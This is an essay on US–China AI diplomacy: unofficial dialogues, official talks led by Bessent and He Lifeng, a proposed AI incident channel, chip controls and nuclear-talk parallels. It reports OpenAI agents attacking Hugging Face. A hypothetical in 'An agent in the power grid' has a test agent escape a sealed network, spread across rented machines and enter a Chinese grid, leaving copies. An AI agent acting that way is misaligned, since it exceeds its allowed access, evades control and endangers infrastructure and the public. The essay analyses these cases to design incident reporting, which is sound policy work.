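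The unofficial teams could have supplied an agenda. A few weeks earlier, Brookings had published four points that the American and Chinese experts agreed on, including human control over nuclear weapons. If the officials did leave nuclear decisions out, they skipped the point the experts agreed on most clearly.

### Two years without a second meeting

The gap that followed probably arose because the badly prepared first meeting gave neither government much reason to hurry into another, and because an American election was only six months away. Harjani warned at the time that Trump might suspend the AI talks if he won.

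In 2025 the two countries fought a trade war, as the United States raised tariffs and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. A truce that autumn capped the tariffs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the relationship has been stable since then. The leaders announced new AI talks only after the truce had held for several months. This suggests the trade war did more to prolong the gap between talks than any disagreement about AI, though the trade war can't explain the eight months of the gap before Trump took office.

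The Brookings–Tsinghua teams held five rounds of talks between the Geneva meeting and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Unofficial talks are useful partly because they can continue when official ones stop. These did continue, but that does not show that either government was listening.

### From Beijing to New York

At their summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi announced that their governments would hold official talks on AI, and they chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Hass noted that the leaders were already due to meet again in Washington in September, so the announcement in effect gave their officials a deadline. He wanted diplomats to agree on the agenda before the talks began, and thought the most pressing subject was AI that makes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure easier.

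R. David Edelman, his colleague in the dialogue, added the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he doubted that the two leaders could discuss anything so sensitive. He was struck that people in Beijing now said technology was moving too fast for their government to keep up, something he had heard Americans say for 15 or 20 years.

The first official session took place on 20 September, a few days before the Washington summit. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

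Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the 2026 talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The same round also covered tariff cuts and the new trade and investment boards. The ministry's wording implies that these talks are a new series, separate from the Geneva talks.

Bessent described the plan on American television the next day. The two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and wanted to discuss protocols next, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He hoped they could agree on the main dangers, and named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often online.

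### Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their summit that week. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry used almost the same words, but called the subject AI where the White House called it "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. As with the Lima statement, the close match suggests that officials had agreed on a text.

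The leaders dealt with military communications separately. Their armed forces are to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to the AP report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that such working-level arrangements could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone. But an accident involving an AI weapon could seem to belong to either the AI channel or the military one, and the governments will have to decide which to use.

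In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent promised that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less keen in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks this confidence in an American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

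The best-known AI result from Shenzhen was an understanding, reported by Bessent, on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes that understanding. Trump and Xi also met Putin there, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks.

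The formal exchange that the governments had promised for November was apparently separate from the summit. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the date of the next session. The two teams had been discussing its agenda, participants and topics online and in person, again within the trade consultations. This is the kind of preparation Hass had asked for. Holding the session after the summit also reverses the order of September, when officials met first and the leaders then approved what they had agreed. The leaders' next chance to approve the officials' work would be a fourth summit, expected in December when the United States hosts the G20 in Florida.

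### Why economic officials are in charge

When the two governments discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, they sent arms control officials. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent and a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade chaired the AI session. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so he probably took on AI as part of that role.

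One advantage is that Bessent and He are much closer to their leaders than the mid-level officials in Geneva were. Another is that China can take its complaint about export controls to someone with influence over them. In November the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to them, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

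A quarrel about trade could stop the AI talks, just as arms sales to Taiwan helped stop the nuclear ones. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, so the AI dialogue depends on a relationship they have to keep renegotiating. It has survived one test so far. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days later. Beijing may have decided the talks mattered more than protesting the rules, or it may not have wanted to spoil a summit it was hosting.

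The arrangement is probably bad news for nuclear veterans, whose best contacts are in arms control offices, defence ministries and the armed forces. CACDA's link to the Foreign Ministry is less useful when the Commerce Ministry speaks for the talks, and a former Pentagon official like Colin Kahl has fewer old colleagues at the Treasury. But the chairmen of a meeting seldom write its technical papers, and officials with arms control experience could still draft the rules for the incident channel. The planned military memorandum also gives retired officers a more familiar subject.

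The unofficial groups closest to trade policy may now have better access. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. A year earlier, that dialogue had recommended making the two countries' methods for testing AI models "interoperable". Bessent's promise to exchange good practice in testing moves toward that. He may have got the idea elsewhere, though, since anyone who wanted to discuss AI safety without restricting either country's companies would probably think of testing.

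The incident channel may also have an unofficial source. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua CISS, suggested communication channels for major AI incidents in an essay dated June 2026, three months before the governments agreed on one. But American officials proposed the mechanism in New York, and they had a more obvious reason to do so. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Xiao's essay is better evidence that some Chinese experts already supported the idea, which may have made it easier for Beijing to accept.

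Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Edelman answered that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, so outsiders can work out ideas that governments are free to ignore. He conceded that unofficial talks can never have more access than official ones, but hoped that they at least contribute better ideas. The record of 2026 is encouraging by that standard, because officials took up several subjects that the unofficial groups had discussed, including runaway agents, non-state actors and model testing. But nobody has shown that the officials got these subjects from those groups.

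### Hotlines and notification centres

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It carried text by teleprinter rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate a message and think before answering.

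A nuclear risk reduction centre does more routine work. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open one in each capital, staffed around the clock, to exchange notices in fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, so that the other side's radar operators could identify the missile.

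Bessent describes the AI channel as a way to alert the other country to serious incidents, which makes it sound more like one of these centres than a leaders' hotline. But much of a centre's value comes from regular use. Staff who exchange routine notices every week know that the equipment works and that someone will answer. They would not have that assurance with a channel used only in emergencies. Kelly and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they urged a "habit of talking". The two governments could practise by sending regular test messages, or by giving notice of large cybersecurity exercises that use AI agents.

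Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it would reduce secrecy without restraining either country's AI or changing the balance of power between them. It has no provisions for verification or enforcement, which may be why Beijing could accept it. Beijing had been slow to answer American proposals in 2023 for launch notifications and a crisis hotline, but a notice about a runaway AI agent would not reveal how many missiles China has or where it keeps them.

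The method clearly resembles nuclear practice, but that does not show that it came from the nuclear talks. According to Lonergan, Bessent explained the proposal by comparing it to "any cross-border activity", in which more transparency is useful. As treasury secretary, he could easily have got that idea from finance. None of the American or Chinese officials involved is known to have cited a nuclear centre as the model.

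### What the AI channel has to define

The governments' September announcements did not say what counts as an incident or what each side would have to report. Officials can copy the form of a nuclear notice, but much of its content has no equivalent in AI.

| | Notice of a missile launch | Notice of an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The launch of a long-range missile | Not defined in the September announcements |
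| Sender | The government that owns the missile | A government that may depend on what a company tells it |
| Timing | At least 24 hours before the launch | After somebody has noticed that something is wrong |
| Evidence | The receiver's own radar and satellites | Records held by the company, and traces in the victim's network |

An AI incident is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it could take so many forms. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that it might be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. His comments appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which also quotes him asking who would sit at each end of the line. The two governments may also want to report different kinds of incident. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international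 security, so a Chinese official might want to report an American chatbot for spreading political material, which an American official would probably consider free speech.

In unofficial talks, teams from Brookings and Tsinghua have been sorting AI risks into tiers since November 2025. These tiers could help a duty officer decide which events to report, provided that both governments define terms like "loss of control" the same way.

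Finding the right sender is harder. Governments own nuclear missiles, but as Edelman points out, no state has a monopoly on AI. If a private company's agent misbehaves, the government can report it only after the company has told someone. Bessent thinks AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and said responsibility for the Hugging Face attack lay with "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". Liability may encourage companies to be careful, but it also gives them a reason to consult lawyers before telling the government. A channel between governments would work better if each country required its companies to report serious incidents quickly.

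Even an honest company may not know what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it, the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the attack for several days before Washington could have explained it. A deadline that starts when the incident begins would therefore be impossible to meet, so it would have to start when the company discovers the problem or when the victim asks.

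Proving that an attack was an accident raises an older difficulty, because a government would need to hand over records of what the agent was told to do and what it did, and these could reveal how capable a secret model is. The victim may also not want to show where its defences failed. Jack Shanahan's unofficial group worked on a version of this problem when it tried to set standards for a national accident investigation that the other country might believe.

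### An agent in the power grid

A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. For example, an American company might be testing an agent's hacking skills in a sealed network when the agent finds a way out, looks for computers it can use, and ends up inside the control system of a Chinese electricity company.

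Chinese engineers notice the intruder first. They trace it to machines rented from an American cloud company, which proves little, because anyone can rent them. The intruder could be a criminal, a foreign intelligence agency or a runaway program. Military planners will fear that someone is preparing to cut the power before a war, and will want to respond before that happens.

With a working channel, Beijing could send the technical details and ask whether the intruder is American. The duty officer in Washington does not yet know, because the company has said nothing and an American intelligence agency, if responsible, might not tell the officer. The officer can safely say only that Washington has received the message and will reply by a certain hour. This gives officials in Beijing a reason to wait, so the protocol should set a short deadline for acknowledging a message and a longer one for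 explaining the incident.

Some hours later, the company recognises its agent and tells the government. Washington can now list the accounts the agent used, say when it got in, warn of any copies it may have left behind, and announce when the company will cut it off. The Chinese engineers can check much of this themselves. If the traffic stops at the announced time and they find the copies where Washington said they would be, they know the sender understands the intrusion and can end it.

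Chinese officials still don't know that the attack was an accident. A government that had attacked on purpose and then changed its mind could send the same message. Instructions showing that nobody had sent the agent to China would be better evidence, but records can be forged. As Shanahan's group had concluded, nobody would believe such an explanation from a government that had not already worked on safety and transparency. The exchange on testing that Bessent promised could help, because Chinese officials who know how American companies test their agents would find an escape more plausible.

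The channel is least reliable if the company discovers the problem before the Chinese do. The company could shut the agent down quietly, and Washington might prefer that to admitting that an American system had been inside the Chinese grid. If Chinese engineers then found the traces a month later, the silence would look like guilt. A government has good reason to report early if it expects the other side to find out anyway, but it may say nothing if it thinks it can hide the incident.

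## What continuity helped and which deadlocks returned

During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, the two militaries' emergency line. The PLA did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that the incident channel for AI could go unused in the same way. The reason in 2023 was probably political, since Beijing had suspended a series of military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan the previous August. Unofficial meetings continued, though, and the Biden administration used them to restart the official ones.

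### Talks that continued through a crisis

Sarah Beran, Biden's top China official at the time, says in the KPBS report that the administration tried out its ideas for renewed military talks in Track II meetings before negotiating on them officially. If an idea fails in an unofficial meeting, neither government has to refuse an official proposal from the other.

Beran's account is the best evidence that unofficial talks can help official ones through a crisis, because she was in government and saw both. It is weaker evidence about the nuclear dialogues, because she doesn't name the meetings, and they can't have included the Pacific Forum series, which the Pentagon had closed in March 2020. The two governments were also restoring talks they had held before, which is easier than starting new ones, and it still took them more than a year.

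The Pacific Forum series was fairly robust until 2018, but it relied on funding from Washington. According to Santoro and Gromoll, Washington warned for several years that it might stop supporting the unofficial talks if Beijing kept refusing official ones, and it eventually did. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue depends on private foundations, which don't require official talks in return. This may be one reason the dialogue has outlasted sanctions and a trade war.

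### Trust and ready methods

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that participants in the nuclear series needed three to five years to trust each other. After that, Chinese participants would clarify a point in a side conversation, or mention that officials in Beijing were arguing about a subject. From the late 2000s, the Chinese participants regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans, who could learn more from these arguments than from an agreed Chinese position.

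AI talks have produced similar candour without nuclear veterans. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told KPBS that people could speak more candidly because they did not need to reach a consensus that would become public. Privacy and repeated meetings seem to matter more for this candour than any link to the nuclear talks.

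Trust between individuals also can't replace interest from their governments. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks that cover AI, says in the same report that unofficial dialogues can "buy time, prepare the groundwork" but need some support from both sides. Some participants complain that the Trump administration pays them less attention than its predecessors did.

Ready-made methods seem to have saved less time than one might expect. Participants in the nuclear talks needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of their basic terms. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams published their first glossaries nearly five years after their first meeting, though they did not spend all that time on definitions.

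Invented scenarios may have helped more, since Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in tabletop exercises and small groups. But this method is not specific to nuclear talks. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four meetings that the centre and mediators from Geneva held with European experts. In one scenario, a military AI system misidentified civilian ships. In another, AI weapons caused unintended harm in a land conflict, and participants had to work out who was accountable. They then discussed confidence-building measures, much as participants in the nuclear talks had, but neither host is known to have learned to use scenarios from those talks.

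### Warhead numbers and computing power

China would not tell the Americans how many warheads it had. The closest equivalent in AI is how much computing power a country has for training models, and what its best models can do. Some proposals for AI agreements would require countries to disclose this information. Kimmel mentions one, Plan A, which envisions declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China, and says Beijing hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control needs.

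This would be the old Chinese argument that openness is a liability for the weaker power, but the parallel is only partial. Kimmel is an American interpreting Chinese motives, and there is no documented Chinese refusal to declare computing power, or documented request for such a declaration from an American official. The Chinese glossary does say that transparency about AI must not harm national interests, and Jacquelyn Schneider complained that Beijing had not published policies on military AI comparable to Washington's.

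An American rule of November 2026 may have given China a new reason for caution. It requires overseas data centres with customers in China to identify their end users before they can get advanced American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A Chinese company that declared its computing power might therefore show Washington which loophole to close next. Chinese nuclear experts similarly feared that a count of China's missiles would help an attacker plan a first strike.

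AI differs from nuclear weapons in that the leading country has at least as much to hide as its rival. The Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on the output of American ones. American companies might therefore resist disclosing what their best systems can do, and both sides could contribute to a deadlock over transparency.

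### Principles before details

In the nuclear talks, China wanted a no-first-use pledge and trust between leaders before it would accept practical measures. It showed a similar preference in space policy in 2008, when it and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space. The Americans replied that nobody could verify it.

In Jack Shanahan's talks on autonomous weapons, the Chinese participants preferred to discuss principles, and the Americans had to push them to work through cases. The Chinese gave way after an exercise showed them that principles would not be enough, so the disagreement did not become a deadlock.

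Later evidence points in the other direction. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical discussions, but criticises it for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the Americans to shape many of the proposed topics. The experts in the China–Europe talks wanted to develop confidence-building measures in phases, starting with technical problems such as biased algorithms and unreliable systems. The Americans had asked for much the same sequence in the nuclear talks. After returning from Shenzhen, Scott Bessent announced a sweeping principle about military decisions, but TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how to apply it.

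The AI counterpart to no first use is only an analogy. Qi Haotian revived the nuclear pledge in his essay on AI, but no Chinese official is known to have asked Washington to promise not to use some kind of AI weapon first. Xiao comes closest by suggesting that the two countries identify protected types of critical infrastructure and consider voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. These promises would be hard to verify too, but Washington would have less reason to refuse them because they would not weaken American protection of Japan or South Korea.

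### Missile defence and chips

Chip export controls are the closest counterpart to missile defence. China complained about them in Geneva in 2024. The governments left the controls out of the AI talks when they met again in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said the controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese would "certainly bring them up" because the restrictions were the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

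China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule. It said the new curbs went against what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The dispute is well documented on both sides and keeps recurring. It has not stopped the talks, but it has kept the subject China cares about most off the agenda. The comparison with missile defence is only an analogy, and none of these officials is known to have made it.

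The analogy is good in some ways. In each case China faces an American programme that could leave it weaker for a long time, and Washington insists on deciding for itself how far to go. China also responds to both by building up its own capabilities. It warned in the nuclear talks that it might need more missiles, and it is now developing its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, according to Reuters.

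But American delegates could say that missile defences were meant for North Korea and Iran. The chip controls are openly aimed at China, so no technical briefing will reassure Beijing. A bargain over chips may be easier, because Washington can change a licensing rule fairly quickly and China has something to offer in return, whereas it had no comparable leverage over missile defence. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire late in November.

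Any such bargain would probably come from trade negotiations. Kimmel thinks the governments should keep export controls in their economic talks and leave AI safety to a separate dialogue. That separation is hard to maintain when Bessent and He Lifeng lead both sets of talks.

### Taiwan and other quarrels

China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan in July 2024. It is not known to have suspended AI talks for the same reason so far.

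The link between AI and trade, however, is documented. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchange within the consultations on economic and trade issues. Earlier that month, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She presented this as a way to help the talks, not as a condition for holding them. If Beijing made it a condition, almost any Commerce Department action could endanger a meeting.

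American officials have tried to keep cooperation on AI separate from competition with China. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. At an unofficial meeting in Beijing in the fall of 2019, some Chinese experts made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, saying the two countries should insulate their nuclear relationship from their wider rivalry. Five years later, the Chinese government instead linked the nuclear relationship to that rivalry.

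Beijing could have broken off talks again over the chip rule of 16 November, but Xi received Trump warmly three days later. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the paper that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. If she is right, Beijing kept talking because of the chip dispute. In 2024 it had suspended nuclear talks that it had never much wanted. This suggests that China is more likely to break off talks when it has little to lose. However, one summit is thin evidence, and the trade truce runs out in January.

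### Did the veterans bring the deadlocks?

One explanation for the similarities is that veterans of the nuclear talks brought their habits and quarrels with them. If so, the deadlocks should be worst in the dialogues with the most veterans and rare among scientists and trade officials. The alternative is that the deadlocks come from mistrust and unequal strength. They should then appear wherever the talks touch on something a government wants to protect, no matter who attends.

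| Dispute | Nuclear talks | Security experts' talks on AI | Scientists' and digital economy talks | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Deadlock over warhead numbers | Chinese proviso about national interests | Support for declaring large training runs, if secrets stay protected | No known request for figures |
| Where to begin | Deadlock over trust or practical measures first | Chinese preference for principles, later relaxed | Specific red lines by the second meeting | Broad American principle without details |
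| American programmes that limit China | Missile defence | Sanctions made the talks harder | Not a subject of the scientists' statements | Chip controls, which Washington will not negotiate |
| Outside quarrels | Official talks suspended over Taiwan | Rounds continued | No known suspension | Tied to trade, but not suspended |

The scientists' dialogues serve as a control because their founders had no record in nuclear talks. In Venice, the scientists called for ways to verify claims about AI without revealing secrets. The same problem made China wary of nuclear inspections, but the scientists encountered it independently of the nuclear veterans. Chinese and American signatories agreed that it needed research and did not treat it as a reason to stop.

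That agreement doesn't show that the governments could avoid a deadlock. A joint statement contains only what everyone was willing to sign, so the scientists in Venice could have argued at length about chips without the statement mentioning it. They also had no arsenal or export policy to defend. The company meetings of 2023 are even less useful as a control because their participants issued no joint statement. Xiao thinks the experts, including those in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, are already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles are political. Her view fits the evidence, though she works at one of the institutions she is praising.

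The official AI talks are a better test of whether nuclear veterans caused the deadlock over chips, which is the one that most resembles the deadlock over missile defence. Bessent and He, who lead the official talks, are economic officials, and neither is known to have taken part in nuclear talks. The chip deadlock is clearest in the talks they lead, so nuclear veterans can't have caused it.

Suspending talks is evidently a general habit of Chinese diplomacy, and it predates the Pacific Forum series. Kimmel recalls that China pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese jet collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001. After Pelosi's visit in 2022, Beijing suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military ones.

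Some disputes about AI have no clear precedent in the nuclear talks. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, find that the two countries disagree about the role of the United Nations and about the values that rules for AI should reflect. According to the KPBS report, Americans also tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese think about the stability of their regime and making their own hardware. Since these disagreements could arise without being carried over from the nuclear talks, the familiar ones could have too.

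The dialogues with the strongest nuclear connections have also made some of the clearest progress, which is the opposite of what the inheritance explanation predicts. CACDA, which co-hosted the Pacific Forum series, signed a joint statement with NTI on biological risks that covered AI. But CACDA and NTI chose a subject on which the two governments' interests largely align, so their success doesn't prove that veterans are good at resolving deadlocks.

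In Shenzhen, the leaders promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account. Chinese participants in the early nuclear talks had used "strategic stability" just as broadly, though they eventually warmed to the narrower American meaning. Their government still prefers the broad one, which suggests that the experts had been reflecting official usage all along and that the leaders did not inherit the phrase from the talks.

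### Weakness and mistrust

Unequal strength explains much, but not all, of Beijing's reluctance to join nuclear arms control. Its conditions for joining have changed several times. In 1982 it wanted the superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and to halve their arsenals. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic" cuts. By 1995 it wanted reductions far beyond those under negotiation, an end to tactical nuclear weapons and missile defences, and a joint no-first-use pledge. Later it said only that it would join when conditions were ripe. If the gap between the arsenals had been the only obstacle, the conditions should have become easier to meet as the superpowers disarmed.

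Britain and France also had much smaller arsenals than the superpowers, but reduced them without waiting for the superpowers to make deep cuts first. As American allies, they had less reason to fear the United States, so weakness probably leads to secrecy mainly when a country also mistrusts the stronger power.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Perry World House cites, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make a more general version of this argument. They argue that inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that the country becomes easier to attack, and that often no arrangement meets both requirements. They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War, so it does not depend on who attended US–China meetings.

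Another possible, simpler motive is to avoid acting. Kimmel reports that American hawks think China gains from slow negotiations because they postpone changes it doesn't want. He adds that either government might want to talk without doing anything. This could explain the moving conditions better than fear does, although the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

Shanahan has noticed one change that counts against a purely structural explanation. Chinese experts used to argue that discussing strategic stability made no sense while the two countries' nuclear arsenals were so unequal. China's weakness still makes it cautious, but on AI he now hears them admit that China is behind in some areas and say that the dialogues are too important to miss.

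On the whole, mistrust and unequal strength explain the similarities better than the veterans' involvement does. The chip dispute and the suspensions are the strongest evidence for this. The evidence on transparency is weaker because neither government is known to have asked the other for figures about AI.

### A technology built by companies

Another objection is that the methods of nuclear talks don't suit AI. Governments own nuclear weapons and change them slowly, while private companies build most advanced AI and release new models every few months. An agreement between governments might therefore be out of date soon after they signed it, or fail to bind the companies building the technology. Perry World House adds that governments want to stay flexible while they are still learning to use a technology.

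Perry World House considers these obstacles real but often overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, because they have to fit it into their training and routines, so an agreement reached now could govern military uses that will take years to settle.

This answer works well for AI in nuclear command or on a warship, where the armed forces decide what to install, but less well for systems that companies run themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the pace of military procurement was irrelevant. Xiao writes that a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. If so, some of the most useful help from China came without either government having to contact the other.

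Xiao describes the wider problem as an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and connecting officials better with technical experts. Kimmel thinks Washington should ask companies and researchers for public comments before the talks, as it did for the new Board of Trade.

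Camp and Bachman make a similar recommendation in a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They want more scientists and industry experts in Track 1.5 and Track II talks, and they want the national laboratories to organise some of the talks. They name Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center as a candidate, so the proposal partly promotes their employer. Still, it sensibly separates carrying over institutions from carrying over experts, because a nuclear organisation could convene the talks without inviting mostly nuclear experts.

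Inviting companies to the talks will not close the gap by itself. Technology companies were represented in the China–Europe talks, and participants still listed the private sector's role as a major challenge. They thought that role might weaken governments' control over important technologies and make it harder to coordinate rules across borders. Nuclear methods for handling uncertainty, such as working through a possible accident in advance, need the least adjustment. Counting and inspecting are much harder to transfer, since a government may not know what a company is training.

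### The Shenzhen declaration

The nuclear deadlocks have shifted slightly. In a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

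Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in the 1980s, and China endorsed it with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council in January 2022. The promise of dialogue is more significant, because Beijing had suspended its talks with Washington in 2024 and given no substantive answer to American proposals on risk reduction. The declaration does not require Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan before the dialogue begins.

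The three-way format may have helped. Santoro and Gromoll report that several Chinese participants in the Pacific Forum series thought Beijing could compromise on transparency more easily in a negotiation with both the United States and Russia, because compromising would look less like giving in to American pressure. The declaration doesn't require any transparency, but the format avoids that political problem.

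There are good reasons for caution about the declaration, which gives no date for the talks and does not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term and China has always rejected. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for action as well. A US–China presidential summit in 2006 had already produced a commitment to nuclear dialogue, but it was never honoured.

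The declaration fits neither explanation of the deadlocks well. No new group of experts had taken over, China was still much weaker in nuclear weapons, and the two countries had just quarrelled about chips. The leaders wanted a successful summit, and a promise to talk required little of them. Chinese participants in the nuclear talks used to say that political trust had to come before practical measures. Shenzhen provided some of that trust, but the practical measures have yet to follow.

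*From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations analysis, describes a missile launch notification agreement between the United States and China as a reasonable next step. Each country already has such an agreement with Russia. Beijing has rejected calls for new agreements of this kind, but it voluntarily warned Washington and others before missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open its own nuclear risk reduction centre. On 11 September 2001, Washington used the American and Russian centres to reassure the Kremlin that heightened US defences were not aimed at Russia.

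ECFR also discusses a voluntary limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, the number in the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay below that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. Beijing could therefore accept the limit without giving up much, but without inspections the other countries could not be sure it was complying. ECFR expects the talks could also stall over who is responsible for nuclear risk. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China acknowledges an interest in reducing that risk and proposes that all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt no first use.
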